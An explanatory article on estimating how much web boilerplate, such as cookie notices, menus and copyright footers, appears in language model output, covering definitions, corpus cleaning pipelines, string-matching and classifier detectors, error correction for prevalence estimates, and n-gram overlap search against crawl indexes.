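# Measuring how often language model generations contain web boilerplate

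## What counts as web boilerplate, and what is its rate in generated text?

Web boilerplate is text, such as menus, copyright lines and cookie notices, that a site's template, software or legal routine places on many pages and that nobody wrote for the page it appears on. Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn to write from large collections of text, much of which automatic crawlers have copied from web pages. These collections include some boilerplate, and the models sometimes reproduce it. For example, Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, print a sample from Llama, Meta's family of open models, that repeats invitations to follow one person's Facebook, Twitter and Instagram accounts.

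The rate of boilerplate in generated text affects how to interpret studies of memorisation, because repeating a cookie notice is a much less interesting form of copying than repeating a page of a novel. No study appears to report this rate directly. Most published figures count text that matches the training data or the wider web, so any estimate of boilerplate has to start from those.

### Kinds of boilerplate

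In web search research, *The Volume and Evolution of Web Page Templates* (Gibson, Punera and Tomkins, 2005) defined template material as "common content or formatting that appears on multiple pages of a site". This includes logos and background colours as well as words, though only the words can appear in a language model's output. Later work on extracting articles from pages instead separated boilerplate from main content. *Web2Text* (2018) classifies every block of text on a page as main content or boilerplate, so advertisements and previews of other articles count as boilerplate, as menus do. *Boilerplate Removal using a Neural Sequence Labeling Model* (2020) likewise distinguishes ads and banners from a page's primary content.

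Boilerplate can be defined as repeated text or as everything outside a page's main content. Both definitions classify most footers the same way, but they differ on much other text. Repetition is the more practical test for generated text, because a model's sample has no surrounding page and often no main content to compare the rest with.

| Kind | What puts it on the page | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
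| Navigation and sharing text | Menus, link lists, social media buttons | Home, Shop, About us, Share on Facebook |
| Footers and copyright lines | The site's page template | © 2018 Smith & Sons Ltd. All rights reserved. |
| Cookie and privacy notices | Consent software, legal departments | We use cookies to improve your experience. |
| Form prompts | Login, comment and newsletter boxes | Enter your email address to subscribe. |
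| Licence texts | Fixed legal wording on software, images or articles | Permission is hereby granted, free of charge... |
| Product and listing pages | A database that fills gaps in a set passage | Compare 3-bedroom homes for sale in Dayton, Ohio. |

The last kind is a template, a fixed passage in which only names, places, dates or products change from page to page. A page made from a template can be almost entirely boilerplate even if no other page has exactly the same text.

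Real boilerplate is often shorter and messier than the examples above. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a large training corpus, lists sign-in prompts, "Read more...", "items in cart" and counters such as "3 likes" among the lines that remained after an attempt to keep only the article. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) shows a photo credit to Getty Images, a disclosure about affiliate links and a newsletter invitation in Spanish among the segments its cleaning system removed.

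### Borderline cases

Advertising is the hardest text to classify. A description that a shop wrote for one product is content, even if it is promotional, while a banner or affiliate disclosure that software inserts on every page is boilerplate. News articles also contain both kinds of text. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) describes cleaning articles from 131 news outlets by reading through each outlet's articles and listing phrases that appeared before, after and within the main text. The researchers removed markers such as "Advertisement Here", but also author notes and key takeaways. Key takeaways count as content if boilerplate is defined by repetition, because an editor writes them for a single article.

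Syndicated news is also not boilerplate. Three hundred newspapers may print the same agency report, but somebody wrote it as the main text for people to read. The agency's standard line forbidding republication is boilerplate. Stock phrases such as "at the end of the day" and the courtesies of chat assistants do not count, because no template puts them on the page. Excluding the courtesies has a large effect. Kwon and Zou found at least one of four polite expressions, among them "feel free to" and "let me know", in 27.8% of the samples in which Qwen models had fallen into repetition. Programmers also use "boilerplate" for import lines and the standard skeleton of a file. That is a different sense of the word and is excluded here, although a licence notice at the top of the same file counts.

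*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) shows how much the rate depends on what counts as boilerplate. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents in FineWeb, an English web corpus that had already gone through extraction and filtering. Navigation and interface elements made up 1.01% of lines and legal and administrative content 0.91%, so a narrow definition of boilerplate gives a rate of about 1.9%. Adding contact and identification details raises the rate to 3.1%, adding promotional and spam content raises it to 5.3%, and counting every line outside the clean category raises it to 13.8%. GPT-4o mini had originally labelled about 16.5% of the lines as not clean, but the researchers moved some back to clean because their labels were very rare or mostly covered good text.

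These figures are shares of lines, and menu lines tend to be short, so the share of text is probably lower. The labels are also less reliable than the decimals suggest. Two people checked 726 lines, and their agreement with the model on whether a line was clean averaged 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were checking labels the model had already assigned, which tends to raise agreement.

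### How much of a web page is template

The FineWeb figures describe text after cleaning. The classic estimate for uncleaned pages is still from Gibson and colleagues, who concluded in 2005 that templates made up 40–50% of the bytes on the web.

They drew 200 sites at random from an IBM crawl of over two billion pages and sampled about 200 pages from each. One method looked for elements of the HTML structure that recurred on at least a tenth of a site's sampled pages. The other stripped out the HTML, slid a 32-character window across the remaining text and flagged every fragment that occurred ten times or more. The window method classified 53% of the text as template content, and the structural method classified 46%. The window method's figure was 66% for catalogue sites but only 12% for news sites, even though media sites have a reputation for using templates heavily.

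Their second sample, from the Internet Archive, had a lower share of template text. From 1996 to 2004, templates made up 35% of the text on randomly chosen sites and 24% on popular ones, and grew by about 6% a year. The headline figure therefore depends on which sites one samples and whether one counts code or words. The random sample excluded pornographic sites and sites with fewer than 200 pages.

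Of some 3,000 distinct template passages, only three occurred on more than one site, a less noticed result that may matter more for generated text. Boilerplate in that sample repeated heavily, but almost always within a single site. Part of this is an effect of the method, which uses 32-character windows. "All rights reserved" is only 19 characters long, so any window containing it also includes adjacent text, often a company's name. Still, the result suggests that most boilerplate is of a common type but worded differently from site to site. The data end in 2004, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the present web.

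### From page to training text

Before a model trains on a web page, a crawler saves the HTML, an extractor turns it into plain text, filters discard pages and lines, and deduplication removes copies. Each of these steps removes some boilerplate.

The usual source of pages is Common Crawl, a public archive. Makers of several early corpora, including Google's C4, used its ready-made plain text. *CORTEX* (2026) compares five pipelines, and C4's is the only one that does not isolate the main body of the page. Makers of newer corpora mostly run an extractor themselves. One extractor, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each as content or boilerplate by its length, link density and proportion of very common words. Resiliparse applies simple rules to the HTML tags and is much faster. Trafilatura tries to keep lists, tables and comments as well as running prose.

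The choice of extractor strongly affects which pages are kept. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three extractors on the same crawled pages, then applied the same filters and deduplication to each result. Of the pages kept, 61% were kept with only one of the extractors. Pooling the kept pages yielded up to 71% more text than resiliparse alone, or 58% more after a further round of deduplication. The 71% figure relies on looser quality thresholds for some of the extractors; with equal thresholds, the gain was about 46%.

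Li and colleagues counted pages and tokens, not boilerplate, so their results do not show how much menu text each extractor leaves in. Two models whose developers started from the same crawl may have trained on quite different boilerplate if the developers used different extractors. Benchmark scores would not reveal this, because on general language tests the differences between extractors were within the noise of single training runs. Extractors also remove content that is not boilerplate; jusText generally drops tables and often drops blocks of code.

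Filtering comes next. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives a typical sequence, with checks on web address, language, repetition and quality, and some pipelines add lists of telltale phrases. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole route with counts, for a family of models whose training data are public:

| Step | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
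| After filters on address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies, such as pages that differ only in header or footer | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages within documents | 9.7 billion |

The final step is the one designed to remove boilerplate. It removed 14% of the bytes but hardly changed the number of documents. The procedure marks any string of 500 bytes or more that occurs more than once and keeps at least one copy of it. The 14% therefore includes long quotations and other repeated prose, and it misses most short boilerplate. A twelve-word footer is well under 100 bytes, so it stays in the corpus unless it sits between longer repeated stretches.

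Deleting duplicate pages is even less effective at removing footers. Deleting exact duplicates shrank *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic pages, by 86%, from 786 million extracted texts to 111 million. This removes repeated copies of the same page, but not a menu that appears on two different pages. If part of a menu survives extraction and the site later changes it, two copies of the same article count as different texts and both are kept.

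### Models and samples

Developers then train a model on the remaining text. They first split the text into tokens, the units a model processes and generates, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A base model is trained only to continue text, one token at a time. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further to answer users in conversation.

To generate text by sampling, a program uses the model to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. If the model gives token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling restricts the draw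 to the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Because boilerplate is very predictable once it has begun, a low temperature or a small *k* should help a model finish a footer word for word.

An unprompted sample starts from a start-of-text token alone, with no instruction or opening words, but the sampling settings vary. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the simplest ones, 512 tokens at temperature 1 with no top-k or top-p limit. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) draws 70% of its 2,000 samples that way and the other 30% with a top-p limit, a third of them at temperature 1.2. It then removes exact duplicates and highly repetitive texts. A boilerplate count on the remaining samples could be too low,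 because this filter also removes boilerplate that repeats, such as a looping menu.

A chat model given no question can still be prompted by its chat template, the markers that developers put around each conversation to show who is speaking. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that these markers alone draw out text resembling the examples from the model's later training. Kwon and Zou left the template off but began each sample with one of 36 neutral openings, such as "Actually,", so their samples are only nearly unprompted.

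### Document rate and token rate

The boilerplate rate of a set of samples can mean either the share of samples that contain at least one piece of boilerplate (the document rate) or the share of all generated tokens that are part of boilerplate (the token rate).

Suppose a model produces 100 samples of 200 tokens each, and 10 of them end in a 12-token footer. The document rate is 10/100, or 10%. The samples contain 20,000 tokens, of which 10 × 12 = 120 belong to footers, so the token rate is 120/20,000, or 0.6%. The document rate is almost 17 times the token rate for the same samples.

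The gap between the document rate and the token rate grows with sample length. If every stretch of 200 tokens has an independent 10% chance of containing such a footer, the expected document rate for 2,000-token samples is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, while the token rate stays at 0.6%. Short chat answers would therefore have a much lower document rate than long unprompted samples even if both contained boilerplate at the same density.

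Repetition can raise the token rate without changing the document rate. If one of the ten footers in the first example loops until it fills 150 tokens, the document rate stays at 10% but the token rate more than doubles, to 1.3%. Kwon and Zou found repetitive text in 6.8% of their samples, and in over 96% of those cases the repetition continued to the length limit. They also report rates of 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen for social media accounts and email addresses, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all samples or only of the repetitive ones. If they are shares of the repetitive ones, the shares of all samples would be far smaller.

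## How well does matching against known template strings work?

String matching detects boilerplate by searching generated text for wordings taken from web templates. It takes little compute, anyone can repeat it, and it works well on fixed wording, such as licence notices. It works less well on menus and footers, which differ from site to site. Nobody appears to have published its accuracy on model output, so the available figures come from related tasks, such as cleaning web pages and grading text with a language model.

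### Collecting seed strings

The search starts from a list of seed strings, and the best-known list comes from the filters for C4. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, describe removing every line that contained "privacy policy", "cookie policy", "terms of use", "use cookies", "uses cookies" or "use of cookies". They also removed lines with the word "Javascript", because many pages had a warning that it should be enabled. They discarded the whole page if it contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in computer code.

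Accounts of these rules differ. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists "lorem ipsum" and the curly bracket among the rules for removing lines, and another version of the C4 paper does not mention policy phrases.

The six policy phrases cover only one kind of boilerplate and miss copyright lines, share buttons and newsletter forms. C4's filters caught those mostly with general rules, which kept only lines of at least five words that ended in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. In generated text, those rules would flag headings, list items and most lines of verse.

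Several public datasets can extend the list:

- Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, provides 2,008 web pages with short snippets of boilerplate, three to eight words long, that a good extractor should leave out.
- Henriksson and colleagues released their labelled lines from FineWeb, including legal notices and navigation text.
- *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes a public copy of C4 without the filters, so the lines that the filters removed are still available.
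- *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that Common Crawl's ready-made plain text is at least twice as long per page as the output of two extractors, and that the extra lines include navigation bars and copyright statements. Comparing the two versions of a page would therefore yield many candidates.

Consent banners need more care because a crawler that saves a page without running its scripts misses any banner that a script inserts. It does receive the JavaScript warning, which most human visitors never see. *Web Content Extraction* (2015) noted that static HTML leaves out a very large part of what a browser displays. A list of strings copied from banners in a browser may therefore contain wording that rarely appeared in models' training data.

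Privacy policies are probably a better source of consent wording, because they usually have their own pages. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) describes a corpus of policies gathered from addresses in Common Crawl, and *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) presents a dataset of about a million documents. Sentences that recur across many companies' policies make good seeds. WordPress also gives its users draft policy text.

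### Turning strings into patterns

A list of exact strings would miss most boilerplate because most template wording is specific to one site. The usual remedy is to keep the fixed words and replace the variable ones with slots.

The text needs normalising before matching, which means putting everything in lower case, reducing runs of spaces and line breaks to one space, and making quotation marks uniform. In source code, comment markers at the start of lines also have to be removed. In a file from the free software project KDE, the Mozilla licence notice breaks after "distributed with this", and the next line has an asterisk before "file". A search for "distributed with this file" fails until both the line break and the asterisk are gone. An Apache licence notice in a script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has a hash sign at the start of every line.

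Comparing two copies of the same text shows where the slots belong. CLiC's *Policies*, a page from the user guide of a program for studying texts, ends with a copyright line, four names and a credit to the software that built the page. In a later copy, only the year in this footer has changed, from 2025 to 2026. The menu above it has changed considerably, which suggests that a pattern for the footer would last longer than one for the menu.

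Sometimes a template's slots are left unfilled. juliechatsplans' *Privacy policy*, from an Etsy shop, still has gaps for the "data controller name" and a web address. Other templates avoid slots by using general terms. The *Cookie Policy* that the compliance company iubenda hosts for one personal site names the site in its heading, but the text below refers to "this Application" and "the Owner". An exact search would find that text on any site that uses the same version.

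| Text on the page | Pattern |
|---|---|
| © 2018 Smith & Sons Ltd. All rights reserved. | © YEAR NAME all rights reserved |
| Powered by Sphinx 8.0.2 | powered by sphinx NUMBER |
| Licensed under the Apache License, Version 2.0 | licensed under the apache license version NUMBER |
| We are committed to safeguarding the privacy of individuals | we are committed to safeguarding the privacy of PEOPLE |
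| Cookie Policy of robert.hawdon.net | cookie policy of SITE |

The fourth pattern matches text from at least two companies. Code Climate, a software company, fills the slot with "individuals", and Planet Mark's *PM Privacy Policy* (2023) fills it with "our website and business visitors and service users".

A slot also needs a maximum length. Planet Mark and the Etsy shop both say they will ask for consent to "our use of cookies" "when you first visit our website", but Planet Mark puts ten extra words between the two phrases. A slot of up to ten words would match both versions. A slot of unlimited length would also match text where the first phrase appears in one paragraph and the second appears in an unrelated remark in the next.

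### Searching and checking by hand

A program then searches the normalised samples and records where each match starts and ends. The evaluator must also decide how much surrounding text to count. A match on "privacy policy" is two words long, but the notice around it may have forty. Raffel and colleagues removed the whole line. NVIDIA's data-cleaning tool NeMo Curator, which adapts the C4 rules, counts paragraphs and discards a document if more than 40% of them contain a listed string. If one match is enough to flag a sample, this choice doesn't affect the document rate, but it can change the token rate by a factor of twenty in the privacy notice example.

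The last step is to have people read a sample of the hits and a sample of the texts without hits. This provides estimates of the detector's two error rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of texts with boilerplate that the detector flags. If 100 texts contain boilerplate and the detector flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 0.80.
- **Specificity** is the share of texts without boilerplate that the detector leaves unflagged. If it wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 clean texts, its specificity is 0.99.

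The readers should not know which texts the detector flagged.

A detector's specificity is lower for whole samples than for single lines, because one wrongly flagged line is enough to flag a sample. If the errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean lines will wrongly flag about 18% of clean 20-line samples (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). Long samples therefore produce more false alarms than short ones, even when the detector and the writing are the same.

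### Why web page cleaners are a poor substitute

Boilerplate removers for web pages do a similar job, but they rely heavily on information that generated text doesn't have. jusText works because menus consist mostly of links, while prose contains many stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Li and colleagues explain that boilerpipe, an older tool, feeds similar features into decision trees. *Fundus* (2024) describes an even older method, BTE, which looks for the region of the page with the fewest HTML tags relative to text. Trafilatura uses rules about the names and positions of HTML elements, first to delete unwanted sections and then to find the article.

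Some researchers compare pages from the same site instead. The pipeline in *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) cleans privacy policies by deleting any passage longer than 100 characters that also appears on the site's homepage. This method can't be used on generated samples because they have no homepage to compare against.

| Signal | Used by | In plain generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text inside links | jusText | Missing, unless the model writes link markup |
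| Ratio of tags to text | BTE | Missing |
| Names and positions of HTML elements | Trafilatura | Missing |
| Repetition on the site's homepage | *Decoding the Legalese* | Missing |
| Length of a block | jusText | Available, but headings and list items are short too |
| Share of stop words | jusText | Available, but legal notices contain plenty of them |

The two remaining signals are most useful for menus. They help little with a sentence such as "We use cookies to improve your experience", which looks like ordinary prose by both measures.

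Even with the HTML, these tools make many mistakes. Foley tested 13 extractors on 1,497 pages and scored them by F1, which combines the share of extracted text that is main content with the share of main content that was extracted. The maximum is 1. Trafilatura scored 0.791, jusText 0.707 and a Python version of boilerpipe 0.687. Foley's own system scored highest, at 0.859. He had tuned it on the same pages, but it also ranked first on 511 pages he had kept separate.

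Trafilatura scored much higher on articles (0.924) than on product pages (0.562) or pages that display a collection of products (0.518). *PACE* (2026) also ranks it highest on article text among the tools that need no hand-written rules for each publisher. These article results are less relevant to boilerplate, because Gibson and colleagues found far more template text on catalogue sites than on news sites.

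F1 measures how well a tool recovers the main content, so it can't be converted into sensitivity for boilerplate. Foley's snippets come closer to measuring that sensitivity. Trafilatura's output contained 6.6% of the snippets that should have been absent, compared with 22.8% for Resiliparse. Goose3's output contained only 2.4%, but it also omitted about half of the snippets it should have kept.

### Line classifiers and language models as judges

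A trained classifier can work from the text alone. Henriksson and colleagues used their GPT-4o mini labels to train DeBERTa-v3, a small language model suited to classification. On lines it had not trained on, the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean ones. GPT-4o mini also labelled these test lines, so any mistakes in its labels affect that figure. A classifier trained to detect only boilerplate might do better, since this one also had to detect citations and formatting errors.

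The measured rate depends heavily on the cut-off applied to the classifier's score, which is the probability that a line is clean. In a sample of a million FineWeb lines, 8% scored below 0.50 and 25% scored below 0.90, so raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.90 would roughly triple the rate. Either cut-off is reasonable for cleaning training data, where losing some good lines does little harm, but in a measurement every good line flagged by mistake inflates the result.

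Another weakness is that the smaller classifier processed each line by itself, whereas GPT-4o mini labelled batches of up to 15 consecutive lines. "Contact us for more information" could end a letter or be part of a footer, and the line alone doesn't show which.

Some classifiers have only been compared with other models. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which introduces a Turkish language model, found no ready-made classifier for low-quality Turkish text, such as gambling promotions and advertising. It used a language model to score about 6,000 documents, trained a second model on those scores, and trained a faster third model on the second model's decisions. The third model agreed with the second on 94.4% of decisions. The second had matched the original scores exactly only 70.7% of the time, though it was almost always within one point on a scale from 0 to 5. The 94.4% therefore measures how closely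 the third model copied the second and doesn't estimate its agreement with a human reader.

A large language model can also act as the judge, reading each sample and deciding whether it contains boilerplate. Its accuracy varies greatly with the task:

- In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968.
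- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checked conversations in which AI agents handled transactions for customers. It detected only about a fifth of the defects, and in one batch it reported none at all.

Finding a cookie notice is probably easier than either task, so a judge with clear instructions might well do better, but this is a guess until someone tests one on generated text. The GPT-5.4 figures also rest on few examples. The judge was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which is consistent with a true specificity of about 0.91 to 0.99.

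### Common errors

The most obvious false positives are texts that discuss boilerplate, such as a news report about data protection law, which may contain "privacy policy" several times. Unrelated text can also match by coincidence. A cheesecake recipe that "uses cookies" for the base would match one of C4's phrases. Longer patterns avoid matching the recipe but can still match a news report that quotes a whole notice.

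Requested text is a related problem. If a user asks a chat model for a privacy policy, the answer will match many patterns, but the model has done what the user wanted. *Privacy Policies over Time* treats the policy on a policy page as content and only the surrounding menus and footers as boilerplate. The same approach works for generated text: count requested notices separately and leave them out of the main rate. This affects chat models most, because an unprompted sample contains no request. (Sentence patterns that chat models repeat on their own, without copying any web template, are a different matter again.)

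A list of English template strings will find almost nothing in German or Turkish output, so a rate near zero there is not evidence that boilerplate is rare. More general rules do not always transfer between languages either. The filter for mC4, the multilingual successor to C4, could not require lines to end in English punctuation. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an early training corpus, reports that jusText is less accurate in other languages than in English and can't process Chinese or Japanese at all, because they don't put spaces between words.

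Lists also become outdated. C4's phrases came from an April 2019 crawl, while Foley's pages date from September 2025 to March 2026. A fair list for a given model should include templates from the years its training data cover, and a sample of misses will show which common templates the list lacks.

A model can invent a footer, such as "© 2021 Harlow & Pike Bakery. All rights reserved." for a bakery that doesn't exist. A pattern with a slot for the name detects this line, but a search for the complete footer in crawl data would not, because the line never appeared on any page. It makes sense to count such lines as boilerplate, since they have the form and purpose of a footer, but to report how many of the hits are invented.

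### Correcting the observed rate

If the detector's error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Let *θ* be the true share of samples with boilerplate, *p* the share that the detector flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flagged samples consist of correct hits and false alarms:

*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*), and therefore:

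*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges.

Suppose a detector flags 3% of samples. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5%. If the specificity is 0.97 instead, false alarms alone would produce the 3%, and the best estimate of the true rate is zero.

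| Specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 0.60 | True rate if sensitivity is 0.80 | True rate if sensitivity is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.98 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A difference of three percentage points in specificity matters more here than a difference of 35 points in sensitivity, because nearly all samples are clean and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rare kinds of rule-breaking posts.

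False alarms can also turn an undercount into an overcount. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 4.8% and too low when it is above that. A true rate of 0.5% would appear as 1.4%, and a true rate of 20% would appear as 16.8%. *Catching One in Five* concludes that any rate from a judge with low sensitivity is an undercount. That holds when defects are common and the judge seldom raises false alarms, but not when boilerplate is rare.

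The correction formula gives a negative rate if *p* is lower than 1 − *Sp*. For the researchers who used GPT-5.4, this happened whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2%, and they replaced the negative rates with zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either figure change the result enormously. Error rates measured on one model's output apply to another's only if the detector performs equally well on both. A phrase list may well have a lower specificity on chat answers about websites than on stories from a base model, so each set of samples needs its own hand-checked texts.

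Estimating specificity precisely requires reading many texts. Ten false alarms in 1,000 clean texts give an estimated specificity of 0.99, but the true value could be from about 0.982 to 0.995. In the example above, that uncertainty alone puts the corrected rate between 1.5% and 3.1%.

Because boilerplate is rare, it is often easier to read every hit. A 3% hit rate in 10,000 samples gives only 300 hits. Suppose about 200 of them are real, and reading 1,000 of the other 9,700 samples turns up five that the detector missed. Scaling up the five gives about 50 missed samples and a true rate of about 2.5% again. With so few misses found, the range is still 2.2% to 3.2%, but false alarms no longer add to the uncertainty because every hit has been read.

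## What does overlap with crawl data detect?

An evaluator can also search a large collection of web text for every part of a generated sample and mark the parts that occur there word for word. This can find a notice that the evaluator has never seen, while a list of template strings only finds wording that somebody thought to include.

Overlap with crawl data detects quotations, song lyrics, news reports and stock phrases as well as boilerplate. An overlap rate therefore measures copying of every kind, and the evaluator has to separate out the boilerplate, for example by counting how many websites contain each match. With the usual settings, exact search misses short footers and many templates in which a name or date has changed.

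### Finding a string in a trillion tokens

Corpus searches look for n-grams, which are sequences of *n* tokens, words or characters. "All rights reserved" is a 3-gram of words. Scanning trillions of tokens for each n-gram would take far too long, so researchers sort the corpus once, usually into a suffix array, and search that.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, illustrate it with the word "banana". The word has six suffixes, one starting at each letter, and the suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order:

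| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

To count "an", a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the string, and repeats. The suffixes that begin with "an" are next to each other and start at positions 4 and 2, so the string occurs twice. Because each step halves the list, searching a corpus of a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. Repeated passages are also easy to find, since their copies end up side by side. Lee and colleagues used this to delete repeated passages from training data.

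Several research teams have since built such indexes for very large corpora. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. It counts a string in one of them, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, in under 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes up less than half as much space as the text. Its searches are slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a long string.

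| Index | Text searched | Type of match |
|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens from four open corpora | Exact |
| infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025 | Exact |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens, the full training data of an open model | Exact |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu | Approximate |

For detecting boilerplate, infini-gram mini's most useful feature is that it covers whole Common Crawl releases as well as cleaned corpora. It also returns the documents that contain a match, along with their metadata.

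*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes everything that the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct trained on, from web pages to example conversations, so an evaluator doesn't need a proxy corpus, which is web text that stands in for non-public training data. However, the public tool is designed to show readers interesting matches, and its filters remove much of what an evaluator needs to count boilerplate. A match can't continue past a full stop or line break, so a menu with one item per line is split into single items, and "© 2018 Smith & Sons Ltd. All rights reserved." is split after "Ltd." The tool then keeps only the matches with the rarest wording (20 for a 400-token answer) and retrieves at most ten documents for each. It would be better for an evaluator to query the underlying index directly.

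### Calculating the overlap rate

Suppose a sample has *N* tokens and the evaluator only accepts matches of at least *k* tokens. Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if token *i* lies inside a run of *k* or more tokens that occurs verbatim in the corpus, and 0 if it does not. The overlap rate is the share of tokens with a value of 1:

*O<sub>k</sub>* = (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *c<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

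For a set of samples, the evaluator calculates a pooled rate by dividing the total number of matching tokens by the total number of tokens. Averaging the rates of individual samples would give a 20-token answer as much weight as a 2,000-token one. Lee and colleagues used the pooled rate with *k* = 50 when they reported that over 1% of a model's unprompted output was memorised.

Other formulas with similar names give very different results. To check whether test questions for language models had appeared online, Xu and colleagues moved a 50-character window through each question, one word at a time, and calculated the share of windows that occurred in the corpus. In generated text, a share of windows can be much lower than a share of tokens. For example, a 400-token sample contains 351 windows of 50 tokens. If it has one 60-token match, only 11 windows (3.1%) lie entirely inside the match,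 but the match covers 15% of the tokens.

### The minimum length

The minimum match length affects the overlap rate more than any other choice. To set their minimum, Lee and colleagues calculated how often a passage of a given length had an identical copy elsewhere in the same training set. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens were very common, and the curve of match frequency against length bent sharply at about 10. They then read a number of 25-token matches, found no false positives, and doubled the length to 50 to leave a large margin for error.

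The 50-token minimum was chosen for deleting text, where a false match destroys something useful. The study's own check found that a 25-token match was already reliable evidence of a real duplicate, so matches shorter than 50 tokens are not necessarily accidental. For measuring boilerplate, that minimum is much stricter than the evidence requires, and it excludes most menus, form prompts and copyright lines.

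A long minimum match length also excludes short texts. In a collection of news sentences that Lee and colleagues examined, 90% of the texts had fewer than 50 tokens, so they couldn't produce a 50-token match even if every word was copied. For the same reason, a set of 30-token chat answers will always have an overlap rate of zero.

If the minimum match length is too short, ordinary writing counts as copying. The *Infini-gram* paper compares human-written documents with 360 billion tokens of other text, after filtering out close copies. At half or more of the positions in these documents, the previous six tokens also appear as a sequence somewhere in the corpus. With a minimum of six tokens, the overlap rate of this human writing would therefore be at least 50%. A larger corpus would raise the rate further because more phrases would match by chance.

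Later studies of chat models have used a minimum of 50 characters, or very roughly 12 tokens of English. This catches far more than a minimum of 50 tokens does, but it still misses the typical footer. "© 2018 Smith & Sons Ltd. All rights reserved." is 45 characters long and "We use cookies to improve your experience." is 42, so a 50-character minimum would miss both unless the model had also copied some of the text around them. It would count the stock phrase "on the other hand, it is important to note that the", which is 51 characters long and almost certainly appears somewhere on the web. Changing the minimum can't fix this, because any length short enough to catch the boilerplate would also catch the longer stock phrase.

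### Counting websites

Once a match is long enough to be a real copy, the number of websites that carry it gives some indication of whether it is boilerplate. The evaluator retrieves the pages that contain the match and counts the distinct site names in their web addresses. Text on thousands of unrelated sites is likely to come from shared software or standard legal wording, while text on three or four is more likely to be a quotation or a reposted article.

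A 400-token sample might contain a 60-token privacy notice, a 55-token quotation from an essay and an 8-token copyright line. The minimum match length is 50 tokens.

| Passage | Tokens | Sites with a match | In the overlap rate | Counted as boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | 60 | 3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation | 55 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Copyright line | 8 | Not searched | No | No |
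| Everything else | 277 | None | No | No |

The overlap rate is (60 + 55)/400, or 28.75%. After the site count, the boilerplate share is 60/400, or 15%. The true share is 17%, because the copyright line is also boilerplate but is too short to count. Reporting the overlap rate as the boilerplate rate would overstate the true share by more than two thirds.

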